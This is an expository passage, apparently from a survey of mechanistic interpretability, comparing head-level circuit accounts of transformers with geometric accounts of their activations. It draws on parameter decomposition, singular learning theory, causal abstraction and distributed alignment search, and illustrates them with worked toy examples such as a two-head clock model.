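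Other pieces are spread less evenly across heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This happens mostly in head 3, with a smaller contribution from head 5. The detection is imprecise, since it can attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Someone who studied only head 3 would find most of the mechanism but miss its division into two overlapping detectors.

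### Would the pieces keep a curve whole?

Parameter decomposition may treat a circle better than a dictionary of features does, because its adversary can switch on pieces that count as unneeded. Suppose a layer copies the circle of weekdays from one subspace to another, and a decomposition splits this layer into one piece per day. Each piece reads and writes in its day's direction. On Monday, the Monday piece alone gives the right output, (1, 0). If the other six count as unneeded, the adversary can switch on the Tuesday piece. Monday's vector has a component of 0.62 in Tuesday's direction, so that piece adds (0.39, 0.49). The output becomes (1.39, 0.49), which is 47% too long and about 19 degrees off. Two pieces that each copy one coordinate of the circle don't have this problem.

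*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues more generally that its method should not split a two-dimensional mechanism into many narrow pieces. But it reports no test on a layer known to build or rotate a curve, and its decomposition is only partly robust to the adversary that the argument relies on. The axes of the two pieces for the circle would also be arbitrary, as they are for singular vectors, so someone would have to recognise that the pieces belong together.

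The paper includes a method for grouping pieces that the model needs at the same token. For a boundary head in Haiku, this method would miss half of the comparison, because the query pieces would act at the current token and the key pieces at the last line break.

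## Does the geometry of the loss landscape pick out heads?

Another way to look for a network's parts is to move its weights slightly and measure how quickly the loss rises. If heads are real parts, the landscape around each head's weights might reflect what that head does. Researchers at the AI safety organisation Timaeus and elsewhere have tested this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

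### Measuring how tightly the data constrain the weights

The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) denote the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. When λ is larger, this volume shrinks faster, so the data constrain the weights more tightly.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the "volume" is a length of 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, w can move by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In the valley where ab = 1, only movement across the valley raises the loss, so λ is 1/2 although there are two weights. Researchers call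 a landscape more degenerate when λ is lower.

Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recounts. A change of basis inside a head therefore doesn't affect λ.

Researchers can't measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they estimate λ with a random walk that adds noise to the weights while pulling them towards low loss and towards their trained values. They multiply the average rise in loss along the walk by a constant c, which sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If we ignore the pull towards the trained values, a loss of w² has an average of 1/(2c) and a loss of w⁴ has an average of 1/(4c). Multiplying by c gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct values of λ.

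### How heads separate during training

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two refinements of the local learning coefficient. The weight-refined coefficient varies only the weights of one component, such as a head, and keeps the rest fixed. The data-refined coefficient measures the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two.

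They studied a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, at many points during its 50,000 training steps. They first classified the heads by other methods. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the other eleven multigram heads, because ablating them mainly made the model worse at predicting multigrams, groups of tokens that often occur together but not necessarily side by side.

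The heads' coefficients started out similar and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by their coefficients over the course of training, the groups matched the types of head. The final values alone were not enough to cluster the heads with confidence. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. This fits the idea that λ measures how much information it takes to specify a head's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so they trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

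The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical coefficients on the original data, but on code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. This suggested that it specialised in patterns common in code. The researchers ablated each head in turn, and the results supported this, as the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters.

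The coefficients also led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. They measured the coefficients on text that followed the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but not those that require heads in different layers to work together. Partway through training, the coefficients began to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer, while they rose for heads in the second. This was surprising because ablation suggested that the first-layer heads handled multigrams throughout training. The researchers guessed that these heads were ceasing to handle some simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer.

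They tested the guess on a second-layer head that helps to match brackets. When they ablated the first-layer multigram heads only in that head's input, the loss on nested brackets rose, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. By the end of training, the same ablation had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. The second-layer multigram heads also came to read more from the subspaces that the first-layer ones write to. They used the loss landscape to decide where to look, but the evidence for the circuit comes mostly from ablation and path patching.

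### Collision detectors in a physics simulator

A similar method has worked on a network that doesn't process language. In *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer-like model to predict how particles move under gravity. Its attention layers move information between particles instead of tokens. In each of five training runs, some heads learned to attend almost entirely to particles that were touching or about to touch, and others did so only under certain conditions.

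As one of these collision-detection heads formed, its learning coefficient usually levelled off, and the correlation between its attention and the distance between particles usually began to change as a power of the number of training steps.

In the one-weight example, if training moves w downhill at a rate equal to the slope, a loss of w² makes w shrink exponentially. A loss of w⁴ is so flat near its minimum that w eventually shrinks only like 1/√t, where t is the training time. A power law therefore suggests a degenerate landscape, with a minimum flatter than a parabola.

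Six collision-detection heads didn't follow the expected pattern, four of them in the same block of one run. No other type of head showed a power law. One head first detected collisions only near the floor, while its coefficient levelled off briefly. It then learned to detect them almost everywhere, and its coefficient settled at a higher value. The changes coincide, but these results don't show that the landscape's shape causes a head to form.

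### Told where the heads are

In both studies, the researchers chose which weights to vary, and the method would have produced a coefficient even for half of one head combined with half of another. The results therefore show that heads differ in ways that match their functions, but not that heads are the right way to divide the network. To show that, researchers would have to compare heads with other sets of weights, such as the combined weights of several heads that write to the same subspace.

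The choice of data raises a similar problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an early paper on parameter decomposition, points out that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues started from a chosen kind of data, while its own method looks for the inputs on which part of the weights isn't needed.

### Looking across all heads at once

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how every head responds to many small changes in the data, then looks for patterns across the heads. It calls each response a susceptibility, which is roughly the rate at which a head's learning coefficient changes when a particular token, in a particular context, becomes slightly more common in the data.

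Suppose three slightly altered versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. If they raise the loss on one token by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, that token depends on the head more than most. Its susceptibility is negative, and Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" the token. If the loss on the token falls instead, its susceptibility is positive and the head "suppresses" the token. The word "suppresses" can mislead, because susceptibility is also positive for a token whose loss stays the same while the average rises.

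They applied this to the same small transformer. For each layer, they made a table with a row for each token in context and a column for each head, and found its principal components:

| Component | Share of variance (layer 0, layer 1) | Pattern in the text | Pattern across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34%, 99.14% | Starts of words and spaces against ends of words | Nearly the same in every head |
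| Second | 1.83%, 0.39% | Induction against ends of words | The induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73%, 0.11% | Mostly closing brackets | Five heads, three of them known to match brackets |

The second component is the best evidence for the method. It separated the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head from the other eleven, although the analysis had no information about which heads belonged together. It did the same in all four transformers trained from different starting weights. The match for brackets was looser, and the largest component doesn't single out any heads. However, a component's share of the variance doesn't show how much the model's predictions depend on it.

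*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows these patterns through training. It plots each token as a point, with tokens close together if the heads responded to them in similar ways. The points formed a long, thin body that thickened as the induction circuit developed. A group of spaces and line breaks separated from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". Tokens further out on the fin tended to have more spaces before them.

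This suggests that the model counts spaces, somewhat as Haiku counts characters. But the fin is a shape in the heads' responses, not in the activations, and the researchers haven't identified a mechanism for it. The fin didn't obviously depend on a small set of heads. The four transformers used different heads for tasks such as induction, yet their plots had much the same layout, so the overall pattern was again more stable than the division of work among heads.

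*Patterning* (2026) reports that deliberately giving more or less weight to training data along the second component made the induction circuit form earlier or later, and that another change to the data stunted the spacing fin. So we can use the patterns to guide training. But extra examples of induction might well speed up an induction circuit even if the theory behind susceptibilities is wrong.

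All this only partly answers the objection, because the table's columns are still heads. If a computation used a few weights from every head, the table could show that every head responds, but not which weights are involved. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares inputs without using heads. It varies the weights around their trained values and measures whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. This can show that a network processes two inputs in similar ways, but not where in the network it does so.

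### Does equal loss mean the same computation?

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats the landscape as useful for interpretability but argues that the standard learning coefficient measures the wrong thing. Two networks can have the same average loss and compute different functions, for example if one is better at code and the other at poetry, but the coefficient counts both as equally good settings of the weights. It is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which trained networks often haven't reached. And it depends on what happens as ε approaches zero, whereas someone trying to understand a network would usually ignore tiny differences in its output.

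They propose replacing the ordinary loss with one that measures how far a network's outputs are from those of the trained network. The trained network is then at a minimum by definition, and a loss of zero means the outputs are the same on all the data. They also propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen ε instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero. If the loss is 0.0001w² + w⁴, the coefficient is close to 1/4 when ε is well above 0.00000002, because the w⁴ term dominates, and close to 1/2 when ε is well below it. They leave open how to choose ε.

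Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested similar ideas in Pythia-1B. They measured how far predictions moved from the trained model's own, and kept the weights close enough to the trained ones that the predictions hardly changed. They compared the results with a bracket-closing circuit of 26 heads and MLPs, which they had found by interventions alone.

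At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the model's 144 heads and MLPs similarly to ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although the researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings.

The comparison over training is less encouraging, because most of the agreement it found reflected a trend that the components shared. As a component's weights became more or less tightly constrained, the effect of ablating it tended to change in the same direction. For total curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move, the median correlation between these changes was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median across the model.

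A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with changes in the median effect. For the 26 components of the known circuit, however, the first correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by having stronger effects along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't increase the count.

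The eight heads in the first layer show another problem with measuring heads separately. Ablating all eight together did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because each can compensate for the loss of others. The sum of their curvatures tracked the sum of their separate ablation effects but not the effect of removing them together. Measuring curvature one head at a time can therefore miss a function that several heads share, just as ablating one head at a time can.

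Ji and colleagues also found that the usual random walk in Pythia-1B left the region it was supposed to measure. It moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates for larger transformers, though it doesn't show that the estimates for much smaller ones are wrong. Within the region where predictions were preserved, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. At one setting, the correction for shapes like w⁴ was 0.032% of the total.

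This matters because ordinary statistics can already measure curvature. The online post *My impression of singular learning theory* asks what the theory adds to the older idea that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. One reply gives the example of a network that outputs a · b · x when the right answer is always 0. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, but more near-perfect settings lie around (0, 0), so the theory predicts that training will tend to end up there. The post's writer objects that all the perfect settings give the same function, so where training ends up among them makes no difference to how the network generalises. The location could still matter for interpretability, because settings that give the same function can divide the work among heads differently.

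### From the landscape to activations

This geometry has some limited links to the shapes in a network's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues show that if a layer's activations span fewer dimensions than are available, some of the weights that multiply them can vary freely. For example, if a matrix turns three numbers into ten and the third number is always zero, the ten weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the output. But this freedom depends only on the dimensions that the activations span, not on the shape they form there, so a circle and a filled disc in the same plane leave the same weights free.

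Ji and colleagues note that changing a component's weights affects the predictions in exactly the same way as making the matching change directly to its output. Researchers can then check which subspace the altered output falls in. The team had already found a 24-dimensional subspace in Pythia-1B that represents which brackets are open. Removing it from the components that write to it lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This connects the loss landscape to a subspace that the model uses, but not to the shape of the activations within it.

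Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Some clusters separated different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for italics. For 259 of the clusters, they found a matching feature in the activations of Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. They warn against reading too much into this match rate, because each token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates several features.

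Wang, Baker and colleagues leave the relation between the two geometries to future work. None of these studies starts from a known curve, such as the one for Haiku's character count, and works out how it shapes the loss landscape around the heads that build it.

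## What would show that two descriptions are of the same computation?

A list of heads and a shape in activation space can both fit a network's behaviour without describing the same process inside it. To show that both describe the same process, researchers need a definition of what it means for a network to carry out a particular computation. Many use one called causal abstraction.

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm. A function f translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. We can run the network and translate the result, or translate the starting state and run the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network only if both routes give the same answer. They also have to agree after an intervention, meaning that someone changes a value partway through. If i is the change to the network, the condition is

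f(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after f(i)

We need interventions to distinguish two algorithms that reach the same answers by different steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) brings path patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods into one framework based on interventions, so the same standard can apply to heads and to subspaces.

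### A clock with two heads

A hypothetical model completes "It is 2 o'clock on Monday. In three hours it will be". The vector at the hour's position has a component in a plane where hour n, from 0 to 11, lies on the unit circle at an angle of 30n degrees. Hour 2 is at (0.5, 0.87). Two heads attend from the last token to the hour and write into another plane. Head 1 maps (x, y) to (−y, 0), and head 2 maps (x, y) to (0, x). The model answers with the hour whose direction is closest to the sum of the two outputs.

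For hour 2, the heads write (−0.87, 0) and (0, 0.5). The sum, (−0.87, 0.5), is at 150 degrees, which is hour 5. Together the two heads have rotated the point by 90 degrees, though neither rotates it alone. The algorithm is "add 3, and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more", and f reads the hour from the angle. Applying f to the heads' summed output gives 5, and so does applying f to the original point and then running the algorithm.

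For the intervention, we take a second text, "It is 7 o'clock on Friday", and copy its hour's point on the circle, (−0.87, −0.5), into the first text's vector, leaving the rest of that vector, including the day, unchanged. The heads now write (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.87), which sum to a point at 300 degrees, or hour 10. The algorithm also gives 10 if we change its hour from 2 to 7. If the model had kept answering 5, it would have been using a copy of the hour stored somewhere else.

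Swapping only head 1's output makes the sum (0.5, 0.5), halfway between hours 1 and 2. The algorithm can't match this because it has no separate variable for each coordinate of the rotation. A more detailed algorithm can, if it computes the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately and then combines them into an angle. Each head corresponds to a different coordinate. Both algorithms describe this network, and merging the two coordinates in the detailed one gives the simpler one. In this case, the head-level and geometric accounts describe the same computation at two levels of detail.

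Suppose each head instead writes half of the rotated point, so both write (−0.43, 0.25) for hour 2. The sum is the same, and swapping the circle still works. But head 1 no longer corresponds to the horizontal coordinate, so the detailed algorithm misdescribes the heads, though the simpler one still describes the layer correctly.

### Finding the subspace to swap

In the clock model we know which plane to swap. For trained networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to search for it, called distributed alignment search (DAS). It leaves the network's weights alone and works as follows:

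1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace k coordinates of the first rotated vector with those of the second, undo the rotation, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

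Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs, then test the rotation on new pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that shows why the rotation matters. It decides whether two inputs are both 1 by rotating the pair by 20 degrees, adding the two resulting numbers, and answering yes if the total is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the rotated numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If we replace the −0.34 in the first case with the 0.60 from the second, the total is 1.54 and the network answers no. An algorithm whose first input had changed from 0 to 1 would answer yes. If we undo the rotation before swapping, the two coordinates are the two inputs, and the network gives the same answer as the algorithm after every swap.

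The number of dimensions we swap, k, also matters. If we swap only the horizontal coordinate in the clock model, the point moves to (−0.87, 0.87), and the answer falls between 7 and 8. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to swap, so researchers don't have to try each number by hand.

DAS finds a subspace but doesn't show how the points are arranged within it. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, the method assumes that some invertible map separates the activations into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that has no effect on behaviour. DAS would accept the clock's plane even if the twelve hours were scattered at random within it, as long as later layers could still distinguish them.

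A perfect score can also be misleading about which variable the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace held the identities of the two words, and replacing both words also replaces the relation between them. In another task, a network had to say whether w = x and y = z were either both true or both false. There the subspaces did represent the two equalities, since Geiger and colleagues could not break them down into representations of w, x, y and z.

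### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that allowing any invertible map makes the definition almost trivial to satisfy, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm for it, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that every possible output can result from some state of each layer.

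These conditions give the map a lot of freedom. If each state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can use the states as labels and rearrange them so that each swap ends in a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. They compared the models with an algorithm that first determines whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. With non-linear maps, swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training.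 With linear maps, the match improved roughly as the model did and was close to perfect only at the end.

The flexible maps had overfitted, and they failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the data used to fit them. A researcher can therefore rule out many spurious matches by testing on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and finding it may be hard. For one algorithm in a simpler task, even the non-linear maps got only about half of the swaps right.

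The other reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this only when there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, and they say they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. But there is a separate reason to prefer them when studying attention heads. Heads read the residual stream linearly, so a head could read a subspace that a linear map can isolate, but not a variable that takes a deep non-linear network to extract.

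This restriction doesn't exclude curves, because a linear map is enough to find the clock's plane and swap the points in it. Only translating a point into an hour is non-linear, and the swap doesn't require that step.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one description may match a network, even under strict rules about what counts as a match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also tried starting from algorithms. They tested only two and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the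 network's activations, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks have no attention heads and their tasks are tiny, so we can infer little about language models from these counts. Still, Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

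They consider the pragmatic reply that if an explanation predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do too. Another reply is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. They also suggest it may be that no evidence can, much as two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

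Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way. A head-level account and a geometric one simplify it differently, so they are not incompatible by this definition. In the clock model, "add 3" and "compute two coordinates" are both correct. Two accounts that assign different functions to head 1 would conflict.

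### Different circuits, same mechanism

The reverse mistake is to infer two mechanisms from two circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by comparing copying circuits in five Pythia models. The researchers gave each model a sequence of random words that ended by repeating its first five, so the right answer was the word that had followed them the first time. They varied only how common the words were, and used an automated search to extract 75 circuits.

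The models seem to copy rare and common words in much the same way, although the circuits for rare words were larger. Connections found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The circuits also differed when the researchers repeated the search with new words of the same frequency.

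The likely reason is redundancy. The search deletes connections that seem to make little difference, and when two routes do the same job, it can delete either. In the clock model with two half-strength heads, for example, if we remove one head, the other still writes a point in the direction of hour 5, so the answer is still right. One search could keep head 1 and another could keep head 2, and both circuits would work.

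Such a comparison needs evidence that it could have detected a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same pipeline found circuits that differed in structure and function. The pipeline's negative result for word frequency is still limited, because the test could miss very small effects and didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a head.

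The results also depended on whether the researchers kept whole components or only selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit raised the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A head-level account doesn't specify which of the heads' connections matter, so it can seem to explain a behaviour because it includes many connections that nobody has explained.

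### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have been arguing about a similar question. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, is that particular neurons and the connections between them explain how an animal thinks, as they explain a reflex. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is that the explanation lies in a space of activity patterns across a whole population of neurons, and in how the brain moves through that space. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (CCN, 2023), by the organisers of a conference debate, attributes the rise of the Hopfieldian view to denser recordings and to the many mental phenomena that single cells don't explain.

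Supporters of the Hopfieldian view argue that wiring diagrams leave out properties that only a population of neurons has. In one experiment, monkeys had to remember a sequence of images, and activity in part of their prefrontal cortex varied along fewer independent dimensions on trials where they made mistakes. This reduction helps explain the errors, but it isn't a property of any single neuron. Supporters accept that wiring matters, but they use it to explain the space of activity patterns, which they then use to explain behaviour.

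The opposite complaint is that a manifold, or space of activity patterns, may be only a description. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that a manifold can't generate testable predictions without a link to the mechanism. A manifold also doesn't determine the wiring. In models of how animals keep track of which way they are facing, activity can form a ring either because nearby cells excite each other or because of a suitable pattern of inhibition. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* notes that it remains contentious whether manifolds are just a convenient summary of correlated activity or reveal something more fundamental.

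Langdon and colleagues want neuroscientists to combine the two approaches, and their best example is the fruit fly. As the fly turns, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons in its brain. More than 20 years earlier, theorists had proposed a circuit that could produce this movement, with "rotation cells" that push the bump one way or the other through lopsided connections. Researchers later mapped the wiring with electron microscopes and found cells connected in this way. They also created a second bump artificially, and the original one disappeared, as expected if the circuit allows only one. In mice, activity also forms a ring, but the cells are scattered and nobody has found the circuit.

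For brains with such mixed responses, Langdon and colleagues suggest that the circuit consists of interactions between whole patterns of activity, and that low-rank connections carry these interactions. This resembles an attention layer, whose heads are also low-rank. *Unifying neural population dynamics, manifold geometry, and circuit structure* (Manoogian, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods for relating circuits to patterns of activity. People who study transformers have a large advantage because they have the complete wiring diagram and can rerun the network after any change. They still have to work out which facts about the wiring matter for the geometry.

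### Four tests for connecting heads to geometry

An account that connects particular heads to a particular shape should pass four tests, all of which the clock model can illustrate.

1. Researchers should specify the geometry independently of the heads it is supposed to explain. They could derive it from the process that generates the data, or measure it on separate inputs. For the clock, they would have to state that the hours lie in order around a circle, at equal angles. If they chose the shape after seeing what the heads do, a match would mean much less.

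2. There should be a rule that leads from the weights to an operation on the shape. Both heads in the clock model attend fully to the hour, so adding their OV matrices gives the layer's effect on the circle, a rotation by 90 degrees. The weights therefore predict that the model adds three hours. If someone edits them so that the sum is a rotation by 120 degrees, the model should add four.

3. Claims about what the layer does should rest on quantities that stay the same when work moves from one head to another. The sum of the OV matrices is the same whether each head writes one coordinate or half of both. When heads have different attention patterns, the quantity has to include attention as well, as effective subspace attention does. A claim about what head 1 does needs separate evidence about head 1.

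4. Interventions should agree at both levels, including on inputs that researchers didn't use to find the subspace. Swapping two points on the circle should change the answer as the algorithm predicts, and changing a head should change the shape as its weights predict. If head 1 writes only the horizontal coordinate, for example, removing it leaves only the vertical one. The model should then answer 3 for every hour from 10 round to 2, and 9 for every hour from 4 to 8. If it still turns 2 into 5, either another component has compensated or the account is wrong about head 1.
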